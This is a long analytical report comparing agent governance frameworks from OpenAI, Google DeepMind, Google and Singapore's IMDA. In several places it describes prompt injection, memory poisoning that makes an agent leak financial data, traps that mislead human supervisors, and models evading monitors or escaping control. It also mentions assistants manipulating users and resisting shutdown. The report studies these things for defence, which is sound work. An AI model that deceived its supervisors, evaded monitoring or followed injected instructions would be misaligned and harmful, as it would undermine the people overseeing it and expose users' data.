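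**Automatic monitoring.** A second AI system can check an agent's reasoning and actions much faster than a person could. The deployer would usually run it, though a user might prefer their own monitor. Shavit called this in many ways the most promising of the seven practices, and welcomed an audience member's suggestion that users could have another company's model do the checking. A prompt injection that works on the agent may also work on the monitor, particularly if the two models are similar. Monitoring also creates privacy risks. The white paper estimated that using the same model as a monitor could double the cost of running an agent, which would tempt competing deployers to cut back on monitoring. The cost may turn out to be lower. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about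 20 percent.

**Making agents attributable.** An identifier that links an agent to its user could deter people from using the agent for fraud, since fraudsters won't volunteer to monitor it themselves. A bank could require an identifier before accepting an agent's payment. Shavit thought deployers would probably have to provide the identifiers. The paper would keep them optional in many settings to limit surveillance, and it doesn't settle how to verify them, though criminals have a strong incentive to forge them. Identifiers also don't protect people who never deal with the agent, such as the victims of an attack that a hacker used an agent to develop.

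**Keeping the ability to stop an agent.** The deployer should make sure that users can always shut down their agents and any further agents those have started. If neither the deployer nor the user acts, the company that runs the computers can stop the agents as a last resort. A sudden stop can cause problems, so agents need a fallback. If an agent is stopped after inviting two of five people to a meeting, for example, a prepared message could tell those two that the meeting may not happen. Open questions include what a computing company would need to know about its customers' agents, and how to prevent it from shutting down harmless ones. OpenAI has since built a shutdown switch for its own research models, and OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the switch halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

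Shavit gives the deployer a part in all seven practices and the developer the lead only in setting default behaviour. OpenAI is still responsible for most of the work because it deploys many of its own models.

### Indirect impacts and omissions

All seven practices concern particular agents and the people around them. Shavit and colleagues also discuss four impacts that arise from many agents together or from society's reaction to agents. They think good practice might help with these, but fully addressing them would need other measures, such as cooperation across the industry.

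The first is **adoption races**. A software company may start using an agent that writes code quickly but occasionally leaves serious security flaws. Its competitors then feel they have to adopt such agents too, without proper checks, and everybody's software becomes vulnerable, even if each company would have preferred to go slower. Such a race would also weaken the seven practices, since a hurried company can cut back on testing and monitoring.

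Job loss is harder to predict, because agents could displace many workers while making others more productive. Small firms might gain expertise they previously could not afford, or large firms might gain more because they can pay for more agents. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* calls for active policy to spread the benefits, which no developer or deployer could provide by following its list of practices.

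Agents could also shift the **balance between attack and defence**. Human staff can defend computer networks partly because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. Networks will become less secure if agents automate attacks more easily than defence, but more secure if the cost of monitoring and response falls faster than the cost of attacks. Shavit and colleagues do not predict which will happen.

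Finally, **correlated failures** occur when many agents break down together, for example because their developers used similar training data. The paper gives the example of a lender whose chatbot fails on 1 percent of loan applications, which a few employees then handle. Out of 10,000 applications, the staff would normally handle 100, but they would have to handle all 10,000 if a shared fault disabled every copy of the chatbot. Such an event is so rare that an employee would struggle to justify the cost of keeping extra staff for it.

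The paper also acknowledges that its practices do not include cybersecurity measures to stop attackers from hijacking agents, although it says hijacking is likely to be a significant challenge. In his talk, Shavit added that the paper did not go far into settings with several agents. The paper also says that its practices would be insufficient against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

The practices exclude training methods because these were changing too quickly for anyone to agree on best practice, and because developers could not guarantee how a model would behave. This explanation is reasonable, but the exclusion leaves a large gap, because a more reliable model is the first remedy in the plane ticket example and the paper gives developers no standard for building one. OpenAI returned to training in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers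 should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on their most advanced models.

### From paper to product: Operator

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots and controlling a cursor, to a limited group of users. As both developer and deployer, OpenAI now had to decide which actions needed a person's approval. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company ranked tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it. The result was three tiers of control:

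- **Confirmation:** Operator asks before it completes a purchase, sends an email or does something else with effects outside the browser.
- **Watch mode:** on sensitive sites, such as email services, Operator pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.
- **Refusal:** Operator declines some tasks altogether, including bank transactions and trading in shares.

Operator also handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, as OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* explains. The ticket to Japan would have fallen into the first tier.

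To measure the effect of the safeguards, OpenAI first ran the model without them on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The model made 13 troublesome errors. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes, while the other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that required it. This test measures only how often the agent asks, and a user who agrees without reading the request gets little protection.

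OpenAI (2025) reported that an updated Operator asked for confirmation in 94 percent of test cases overall and before every financial transaction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor asked in 91 percent of cases overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and also before every financial transaction. But the successor refused only 89 percent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98 percent for the updated Operator.

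Operator also had defences against prompt injection, which the white paper had left out. In 31 test scenarios chosen because the attacks had worked on earlier versions, the model followed the attacker's instructions 62 percent of the time without safeguards and 23 percent with extra training and other measures. A separate monitor, which paused the agent when it detected an attack, caught 76 of 77 attempts and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. These are good results against known attacks, but OpenAI expected attackers to invent new ones.

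OpenAI has since looked for ways to interrupt people less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of Codex in which a second AI approves or rejects risky actions in the user's place.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations, mainly under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control.

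OpenAI calls these risks "systemic", but in this legal sense the word refers to severity. The definition includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If an agent caused such a disaster through one traceable attack, it would count as direct harm in this report. Small shops gradually losing their customers to shopping agents would count as systemic harm, but that harm would probably fall outside the framework.

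| | White paper (2023) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems, increasingly as they become more agentic | OpenAI's most advanced models, whether or not they run agents |
| Harms covered | Direct harm of any size, plus a discussion of four indirect impacts | Severe harm in four categories |
| Who must act | Developers, deployers and users | OpenAI |
| Purpose | To start a discussion about good practice | To show compliance with the law |

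The 2026 document is therefore narrower in most respects. It covers only harms far larger than the ticket to Japan, and its categories don't include job loss or adoption races. These omissions are weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped caring about such risks, because the company wrote the document to meet baseline legal requirements.

The framework is narrower in scope than the white paper but much firmer. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model without further safeguards if its remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework also sets out a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities and names the companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. For the gravest harms, there is now an identifiable party of the kind the white paper wanted. But OpenAI still judges for itself whether a risk is acceptable, and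 says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

The section on loss of control is the most relevant to agents and has three tiers. A Tier 1 model can complete multi-step tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations when prompted to. A Tier 2 model is roughly as capable as an expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. Two of the seven practices from 2023, legible reasoning and automatic monitoring, would therefore become unreliable at Tier 2. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory, and its approach to manipulation is at an even earlier stage.

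The framework may soon change. It applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on severe risks, to specific legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting that policy, after a model called Astra came close to the policy's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

In its October policy paper, OpenAI went back to dividing responsibility among several parties. In 2023 the company's researchers had made no strong recommendation about how to structure accountability and had hoped mainly to start a discussion. At least on security, OpenAI now asks governments to pass laws requiring developers, deployers, users and the services that host models to secure the systems they control.

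## Google DeepMind's work on advanced assistants, and Google's on agent security

OpenAI's white paper was mainly about who could prevent an agent's mistakes. Four months later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) also covered whose interests an agent should serve and how relying on one for years might affect people. Google affiliations were listed for 52 of the paper's 57 authors, most of them at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The paper is written for developers, policymakers, academic researchers and the public. It is more than 200 pages long and suggests what to read for those who have only ten minutes.

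*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) is only 17 pages long and is written for people who build agent products. It mainly covers hijacked agents and excessive permissions, so its account of the risks is quite different from the one in Google DeepMind's work on advanced assistants.

### What counts as an assistant

Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. For example, a user might ask the assistant to book a restaurant table for that evening. The assistant asks what cuisine, location and time the user wants, checks the user's calendar, searches the web, offers some options and fills in the booking form on the restaurant's website.

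This definition is narrower than the accounts of Chan and colleagues or OpenAI because people must be able to instruct the system in ordinary language. It would exclude the price-setting algorithms at German petrol stations. But it does not depend on how well the system works. An assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, whereas OpenAI's paper would treat an unreliable system as less agentic.

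An assistant acts in line with expectations when it avoids surprising the user and checks with them before doing something they might not foresee. Buying the plane ticket to Japan fails this test, even though the agent was pursuing the user's own goal. Expectations can't be the only standard, however, because a user may expect an assistant to do something that harms other people.

### Four parties and eight kinds of misalignment

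Much work on alignment is about one agent and the person or group it serves. Gabriel and colleagues describe a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They include the assistant because it might pursue goals of its own, although they assume that such assistants have no moral standing. Society includes people who don't use assistants. "Developer" covers companies, researchers, collectives and states. They don't list deployers separately, so they don't distinguish the firm that trained a model from the firm that built it into a product.

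An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms users or society and benefits nobody. Gabriel and colleagues list eight cases:

| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | The assistant steers its user towards goals that it can fulfil more easily |
| Assistant | Society | The assistant manipulates its user in a way that spreads misinformation |
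| User | Society | A user's assistant wins jobs or public services at the expense of people who have no assistant |
| Developer | User | A company designs its assistant to keep users dependent or to extract information from them |
| Developer | Society | A company profits from its assistant and ignores the environmental damage |
| Society | User | The assistant unduly restricts its user's freedom for the sake of national security |
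| Nobody | User | The assistant breaks down in a way that harms its user |
| Nobody | Society | The assistant treats people unfairly although no one benefits |

The developer appears twice as a possible wrongdoer. OpenAI's white paper also gave developers responsibilities, but in its plane ticket example the developer's failing was an unreliable model, whereas here the developer may gain from the harm. Gabriel and colleagues write that a company may tune an assistant to please users in the short term in ways that harm their well-being, or profit from making it hard to switch to a rival. They make this criticism of companies in general, but the chatbots they name as having fallen short of society's values are both Microsoft's: Tay, which picked up racist language from its users, and Bing Chat, which behaved in threatening and manipulative ways.

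The table omits cases where an assistant favours the user at the developer's expense. Strong privacy protections might do this by denying the company valuable data, but Gabriel and colleagues regard this as a commercial problem and not necessarily an ethical one. They also leave out cases where the assistant itself gains at the developer's expense, for example by evading the company's controls, though they accept that other kinds of misalignment are possible.

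The hardest word to interpret in the account is "disproportionately". A personal assistant has to take its user's side to some extent, and Gabriel and colleagues want it to be "loyal but not too loyal". Reserving every table in town for the user is clearly too loyal, and booking the last free table probably isn't, but many cases lie in between. An influential standard holds that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless, which Gabriel and colleagues find useful but incomplete. It doesn't settle what to do when helping one person harms another, or when an honest answer would expose somebody's private information.

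Overruling users for their own good isn't a solution either, because people could lose control of their lives to an assistant meant to help them. An assistant should therefore benefit its user when the user asks, and in the way the user expects. When a user's interests conflict with other people's, Gabriel and colleagues look to rights and to principles that emerge from fair public deliberation. They acknowledge that developers often choose the principles for training privately, and expect the public to keep asking, "Who gave you the right to decide?" They point to experiments with more participatory methods, but companies can't yet use these to determine whether their own assistants are too loyal to users.

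### Harms that come from the relationship with the user

An assistant that talks fluently and knows a lot about its user can become more than a tool, and Gabriel and colleagues discuss the consequences in several chapters. One is **manipulation**, which means covertly bypassing a person's judgement, for instance by exploiting anxiety or low self-esteem. It might benefit the assistant, its developer or a third party.

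**Attachment** can be emotional or material. Emotionally attached users may disclose things they would otherwise keep private, feel responsible for the assistant's well-being, or withdraw from other people because the assistant is always agreeable. Material dependence is less dramatic but may affect more people. Once an assistant handles someone's schedule, information and social arrangements, it becomes hard to give up. This gives more power to the developer, who can change the terms or end the service.

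**Misplaced trust** can concern how competent an assistant is or whose interests it serves. Misleading marketing can persuade people that an assistant can do a task safely when it can't, and a friendly, humanlike manner can persuade them that it is entirely on their side. Users also need to judge whether to trust the developer, whose interests may differ from theirs even if the assistant works well.

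**Privacy** is at risk because an assistant needs a lot of personal information to be useful. It may also share that information with businesses or other assistants, and society has not agreed on rules for these exchanges. For example, an assistant booking a table may need to mention the user's allergy, but the restaurant doesn't need to know why the user is free that evening.

These harms reinforce one another, since a trusting user discloses more and is then easier to manipulate. They can also occur without a malfunction or an attacker, so the user may gladly approve every action, and human approval offers little protection. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that assistants always identify themselves as AI and not claim to have feelings. They also suggest age restrictions, warnings after long sessions and plans for protecting users when a service closes. Much of this advice is only that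 developers "consider" a measure.

### Harms at the scale of society

Other harms, including problems with cooperation, appear only when many people have assistants. Gabriel and colleagues warn that assistants may make credible threats to force concessions from others. They also anticipated the conflicts and feedback loops that Hammond and colleagues later examined in more depth.

**Access** problems can take three forms. Some people may have no assistant, and others may have one that works less well for people like them. A third group may have to use a bad assistant because it is the only way to get something they need, such as a government service. Selling more assistants might help the first group but could make things worse for the third.

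Assistants may also damage the supply of **information** by telling users what fits their existing views, flooding the internet with plausible but poor material, and helping propagandists target individuals. In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues found only limited evidence that assistants would cause a net loss of **jobs**, though they thought that some activities would need fewer workers. They were similarly unsure about the effect on the **environment**, which depends on the size of the models, how much people use them, the hardware, the source of the electricity, and indirect effects such as greater demand for computing.

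Most of these are systemic harms. OpenAI's white paper discussed a few of them as indirect impacts outside its seven practices, but Gabriel and colleagues give each a chapter. They also propose responses, such as designing for disadvantaged groups from the start and publishing energy use. Many of their predictions are tentative, and they describe their method as speculative ethics informed by evidence.

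### The evaluation gap

Developers cannot find many of these harms by testing only the model. Gabriel and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap" and propose testing at three layers: what the AI system can do, how people interact with it, and how widespread use affects society.

For misinformation, for example, testers at the first layer count an assistant's false statements. At the second they measure how often people believe them, and at the third they study how far falsehoods spread as more people adopt assistants. A fairly accurate assistant could do more damage than an inaccurate one if people trusted it more or if many more people used it.

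The gap has practical causes, though problems that aren't measured are less likely to be fixed. Studies of users need participants, time and ethical review, and attachment may take months to develop, so a single session would miss it. Manipulation and inappropriate relationships are also hard to measure. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that companies start by extending the work of their existing user-testing teams. They also warn against treating evaluation as complete, because people will use assistants in unexpected ways and some measurements would invade privacy.

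The way Gabriel and colleagues divide responsibility for the three layers is less convincing. Model developers are mainly responsible for the first and product developers for the second, which partly restores the distinction between developer and deployer that the four-party account lacks. The third falls mainly to "public stakeholders" with specialist knowledge of subjects such as finance or the environment. They may understand the harms best, but they are also the most likely to lack the data, a problem the paper mentions only briefly.

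### Google's approach to agent security

Díaz and colleagues focus on two risks. Rogue actions are things an agent does that are unintended, harmful or against policy. Sensitive data disclosure is the improper release of private information. Prompt injection can cause both, as can ordinary misunderstanding. An agent asked to "email Mike about the project update" might choose the wrong Mike and send him confidential material.

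Prompt injection is hard to prevent because the model receives trusted instructions and outside material in one combined prompt, and current models do not rigorously separate the two. An agent also repeatedly reads new material and revises its plan, and each round gives an attacker another opportunity. If malicious instructions enter the agent's memory, they can influence later tasks unrelated to the material they came from.

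Díaz and colleagues propose three principles for the builders of agent products:

- **Human controllers:** every agent answers to identifiable people, whose commands the system can tell apart from other text, and they confirm critical or irreversible actions.
- **Limited powers:** the system applies least privilege and adjusts an agent's permissions whenever the task changes. A general-purpose agent should be unable to delete files while it helps with creative writing, for example.
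- **Observable actions:** secure logs record what the agent received, which tools it used and what it produced, along with its reasoning where possible.

Two layers of defence put these principles into practice. The first is a policy engine, ordinary software outside the model that checks each action before it happens. In the paper's example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. It would have blocked an expensive ticket to Japan even if the agent had inferred with high confidence that the user wanted one, but it would also block a ticket the user did want. A rule about single purchases could also allow many small ones unless the engine took earlier actions into account. Fixed rules handle context poorly too, since emailing a document's contents may be what the user asked for or may be theft.

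The second layer uses AI to handle such cases. Developers can train the model on examples of attacks, use smaller "guard models" to flag suspicious inputs and outputs, or use a model to predict whether a plan will end badly. These methods are more flexible than fixed rules, but new attacks can still get past them, so Díaz and colleagues would not rely on them alone for critical actions.

Díaz and Olive (2025) call this an "aspirational framework" in their abstract. Their paper reports no test results, unlike OpenAI's system card for Operator. In *Google's approach to AI Agents*, a review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, a security specialist treats the paper as a high-level threat model, meaning a structured account of what could go wrong. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, promotes the same approach.

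### How the two framings differ

Both documents recommend that agents check with users before taking certain steps, and Gabriel and colleagues include prompt injection among their many risks. But the documents differ over who might do wrong. Díaz and colleagues see the danger as coming from attackers and the agent's own errors, and they treat the company that builds the product as the user's protector. They use "alignment" to mean that an agent's actions reasonably match what its user intends, which leaves out society and the developer's own motives.

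An agent could therefore satisfy all three security principles and still be misaligned according to the 2024 account. For example, a shopping assistant might gain its user's affection and then recommend whatever earns its developer the most money. If each purchase cost less than $100, the user was happy to make it, and the log was complete, a security team would find no intruder and no rogue action, even though the developer was gaining at the user's expense.

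Gabriel and colleagues' framework has a smaller gap of its own. Its table of eight misalignments has no row for a criminal who hijacks an assistant to rob its user, so they cover attackers in a separate chapter. Their advice is also harder to carry out, because an engineer can program a spending limit but not a rule against favouring the developer disproportionately.

Much of the contrast arises because a security paper has a narrower scope than a study of ethics. None of the security paper's three authors was among the 57 who wrote the earlier work. The contrast is therefore poor evidence that Google changed its mind about manipulation or dependence, though commercial incentives may have influenced which risks became product guidance. Google addressed security again in its 2026 response to the US government's request for comment.

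### Traps for agents, and research on groups of agents

Google DeepMind's 2026 paper "AI Agent Traps" brings the two framings somewhat closer together. A trap is material that an attacker places in an agent's surroundings to mislead or hijack it. According to The Decoder's news report on the paper, *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, the researchers sort traps by their target: an agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory, its actions, a network of agents, or the human supervisor.

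The last of these, traps for supervisors, is a serious problem for human approval. A hijacked agent might give its supervisor misleading summaries or induce approval fatigue. Confirmation protects people only if they can trust what the agent tells them about the action. Manipulation of the user, a central concern in 2024, thus reappears as a security risk, but the manipulator is now an outside attacker instead of the developer. A co-author of the paper said that researchers had demonstrated attacks of every type, though the paper describes traps for supervisors as largely unexplored.

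The proposed defences include tougher training, filters, web standards for marking content meant for AI, and ways to check where information comes from. The researchers also identify an "accountability gap" in the law, which does not make clear whether the agent's operator, the model's provider or the website's owner is liable if a hijacked agent commits a financial crime. OpenAI's principle that somebody should be accountable for every direct harm does not determine who that should be in such a case.

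Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), published on 11 June, announced up to $10 million for outside researchers. Its partners were Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google's charity, Google.org. The announcement says that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation, so at least part of the evaluation gap had persisted for two years. The money is for four kinds of work:

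- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the study of how groups of agents behave and fail
- stress tests of the systems that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments
- methods for monitoring agents in use and limiting collective harm

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* justifies paying outsiders to do this on the grounds that market forces will solve some of the problems, but others will "fall through the gaps". That seems likely when harm arises from interactions between different companies' agents, since no single company would capture the benefit of preventing it.

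The fund addresses part of the third layer of evaluation from 2024, but none of its four priorities concerns the second layer, where attachment and misplaced trust would show up. A week later, in *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) introduced "Three Layers of Agent Security", a Google DeepMind paper for policymakers. The paper's layers are individual agents, multi-agent systems and the wider ecosystem, and it has no separate layer for the person using the agent.

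## Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is a manual for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build their own or buy them. A bank that buys an agent, for example, has to decide which tasks to give it and which employee answers for its mistakes. OpenAI and Google both sell agents, and their frameworks cover building agents more than running them inside another organisation. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May, then updated version 1.5 on 5 June.

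Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It extends a general AI framework from 2020, and MDDI describes Singapore's approach as setting guardrails while leaving space for innovation. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework does not create this liability or explain the laws behind it, so a company that follows all the advice could still lose a lawsuit.

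### What an agent can do and what it may decide

IMDA calls the range of actions open to an agent its **action-space**, and separates this from its **autonomy**. The action-space depends on the agent's tools and its permissions to use them, while autonomy depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. The framework illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent:

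| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller action-space** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one; cannot change files or use the web | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach outside systems |
| **Larger action-space** | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features by itself |

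An agent's action-space and its autonomy need different controls. Removing write access shrinks the action-space, and this limit holds even if the agent misunderstands its task. Requiring approval reduces autonomy, but this works only while the approver pays attention. An agent that reads any file without supervision may therefore be safer than one that changes files under supervision. It is difficult to limit the action-space of agents that operate an ordinary computer, because a single tool lets them do almost anything a person could do with a browser.

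### Five harmful outcomes, and how new they are

Both versions list five things that can go wrong when an agent malfunctions:

- **Erroneous actions:** the agent books a medical appointment on the wrong date or writes flawed code.
- **Unauthorised actions:** it skips an approval that company policy requires.
- **Biased or unfair actions:** it treats some groups worse when it selects suppliers, awards grants or screens job applicants.
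- **Data breaches:** it reveals customer details or trade secrets, either because an attacker exploits it or because it does not recognise them as sensitive.
- **Disruption to connected systems:** it deletes code that a live service depends on, or overwhelms another system with requests.

IMDA argues that the underlying risks are familiar, because agents are software built on language models. They inherit software flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. They also inherit the known problems of language models, including hallucination, bias and prompt injection. But these problems take new forms in agents. Hallucination can produce false statements in a chatbot, and may also lead an agent to call a tool that doesn't exist, give a real tool the wrong input or make a plan that cannot work.

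This claim is reasonable for a single agent, and useful because a company can build on the security and testing it already has. It is less convincing for groups of agents. A footnote in version 1.0 credited the World Economic Forum with identifying "a new class of failure modes" in such groups, which was hard to reconcile with the main text. Version 1.5 drops the footnote and says that researchers are still studying how far groups of agents bring "qualitatively different risks".

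The focus on malfunction also leaves out some risks. A pricing agent that learns to keep prices high may harm customers while doing what its owner wants. Neither version lists agents that resist shutdown or deceive their supervisors, although the Berkeley profile had covered loss of control at length three months before version 1.5. The closest warning in version 1.5 is that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

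### What makes one use riskier than another

The framework treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. In version 1.5, five factors raise the impact of a failure:

- a field with little tolerance for error, such as payments
- access to sensitive data
- access to outside systems
- a wide scope of action, especially the power to change data as well as read it
- actions that are hard to undo

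An agent that schedules meetings can move them if it makes a mistake, for example, but one that emails customers cannot take the emails back. Another five factors raise the likelihood of failure:

- greater autonomy
- a more complex task
- access to outside systems
- an outside supplier that provides or runs the agent
- a complex system, such as several agents that make decisions together

Access to outside systems appears in both lists because an agent can leak data to those systems, and they can expose the agent to prompt injection. The framework doesn't weight or score the factors, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent. Version 1.5 adds that some tasks are better suited to a fixed workflow than to an agent.

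### The four dimensions

IMDA groups its advice into four dimensions. Under **"assess and bound the risks upfront"**, a deployer chooses a suitable task and then limits the agent through least privilege, fixed procedures and isolated computing environments. Each agent needs its own identity, and a person, department or supervising agent must be accountable for it. Users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Otherwise, an employee could use an agent to read salary files they aren't allowed to open.

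Under **"Make humans meaningfully accountable"**, the framework divides responsibility for agents within a company. Leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agents, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. The framework also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

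The framework's main concern here is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far. Version 1.5 therefore suggests measuring how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people approve without checking, but it could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Testing reviewers with a few deliberately bad requests would help show which is true.

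**"Implement technical controls and processes"** covers testing, gradual release and monitoring. Testers should examine the whole workflow as well as the final output. Google and three Singapore agencies tested an agent that helps citizens apply for social assistance in this way. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it knew. Checking only whether the agent had completed the form would have missed the problem.

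Finally, under **"enable end-user responsibility"**, the framework distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers, from employees who use agents in their work. Customers should know they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and whom to contact if they are unhappy with a decision. Employees also need training. The framework suggests that deployers might ask users to double-check everything an agent tells them, but this would be hard for customers who asked because they didn't know the answer.

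### Dayos: three questions and three tiers

The most detailed example of risk assessment comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that makes software to automate office work. Dayos replaced ServiceNow, the commercial product it used to handle employees' requests for IT help, with an agent built on its own platform. The agent reads each request, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

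Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of request on three questions:

1. How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
2. Can the action be undone?
3. Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores placed each type in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user is satisfied, without an engineer |
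| 2 | 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Out of 1,000 requests, the agent would handle 600 without an engineer, engineers would review its proposals for 300, and people would do the remaining 100 themselves. Engineers would therefore concentrate on the 40 percent where mistakes matter most, which should also reduce approval fatigue. A reviewer audits a sample of Tier 1 cases biweekly, using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence scores.

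Dayos reasons that Tier 1 errors do no lasting damage because every action is reversible, but this is doubtful in some cases. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can lock the account again but cannot take back files the impostor has already copied. The difference between an access request (Tier 1) and a permission change (Tier 3) also looks small, and the case study does not explain it. Nor does it report how often the agent made mistakes or what the audits found, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence that it works.

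### OpenClaw: a permissive agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that works as a personal assistant through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It began as a hobby project and spread quickly after its release in November 2025. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from 14 May, identifies five concerns:

- **Immaturity:** by late April, a vulnerability database listed more than 400 flaws related to OpenClaw, including over 100 rated high and more than 10 rated critical.
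- **Weak access control:** by default, the agent can open any file that its user can. In a shared chat channel, it may follow instructions from anyone present.
- **Exposure of data:** it may send messages, files and emails to an outside model provider without the user realising.
- **Malicious add-ons:** researchers had found 824 malicious "skills" in a public marketplace by 16 February, up from 341 on 1 February.
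- **Memory poisoning:** an attacker can plant instructions in the agent's long-term memory, where they survive a restart.

Poisoned instructions can be hard to spot because each may look harmless on its own. In the case study's example, one instruction tells the agent to gather all the relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. Another tells it to copy any data gathered this way to an external backup. The next time the agent prepares a financial report, it therefore sends the company's data to that backup.

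IMDA applies the four dimensions to these problems. To bound the risks, it advises against using the open-source version for critical systems or financial transactions. It also advises deployers to run several agents with narrow roles instead of one powerful agent, keep agents off devices with sensitive data, and deny them administrator rights. To keep people accountable, it recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Software outside the agent should enforce this requirement where possible, since the agent may ignore or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

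The longest part of the framework is its technical advice. The agent should not be able to change its own shutdown switch, network limits or logs. It should also never hold real passwords. It sends a placeholder, and an intermediary service fills in the real credential from a secure store. Before launch, testers should try to get the agent to take forbidden actions. For example, they might ask it to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. After launch, the deployer should keep permanent logs, install security updates and be ready to rebuild the system from a clean copy. To help end users use the agent responsibly, the deployer should give them training and clear guidance.

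Much of this is beyond an individual who installs OpenClaw at home and is both its deployer and its user. Because the framework focuses on deployers, the case study makes no recommendations to OpenClaw's makers, although safer default settings would protect everybody at once. According to the case study, an assistant needs broad access to be helpful, and accepting the risk that comes with it should be a deliberate choice.

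### What changed between versions 1.0 and 1.5

IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. It grew from 27 pages to 53, partly because of 15 new case studies. These are the main changes to the guidance:

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of an agent | Model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and protocols | Adds controls, and logging and monitoring |
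| Autonomy | Freedom to decide when and how to act | Freedom to decide how to act |
| Closest human involvement | A person directs and approves every step | A person reviews and approves every action |
| Multi-agent risk | Cascading errors and unpredictable outcomes | Adds agent sprawl, miscoordination, conflict and collusion |
| Risk factors | Eight | Ten, with outside suppliers and system complexity added |
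| Agent identity | Unique; may need a link to a responsible person or department | Unique and cryptographically verifiable, with a responsible party and a central register |
| Checks on human approval | Training and regular audits | Adds rejection rates, response times and automatic refusal if no approver is available |
| Agents from outside suppliers | Check contracts and security features | Also require disclosure of capabilities and data handling |
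| Choice of controls | Examples of controls | Adds a preference for fixed limits over instructions in a prompt, and a review process for changes |
| Loss of skills | Employees may lose basic knowledge as agents take over entry-level work | Adds that they may be unable to take over when agents fail |

The new material on groups of agents starts with agent sprawl, the spread of agents that nobody manages centrally. It then covers the three failures that Hammond and colleagues described, with examples from business. In the example of conflict, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints while a revenue protection agent blocks them. In the example of collusion, competitors' pricing agents watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones.

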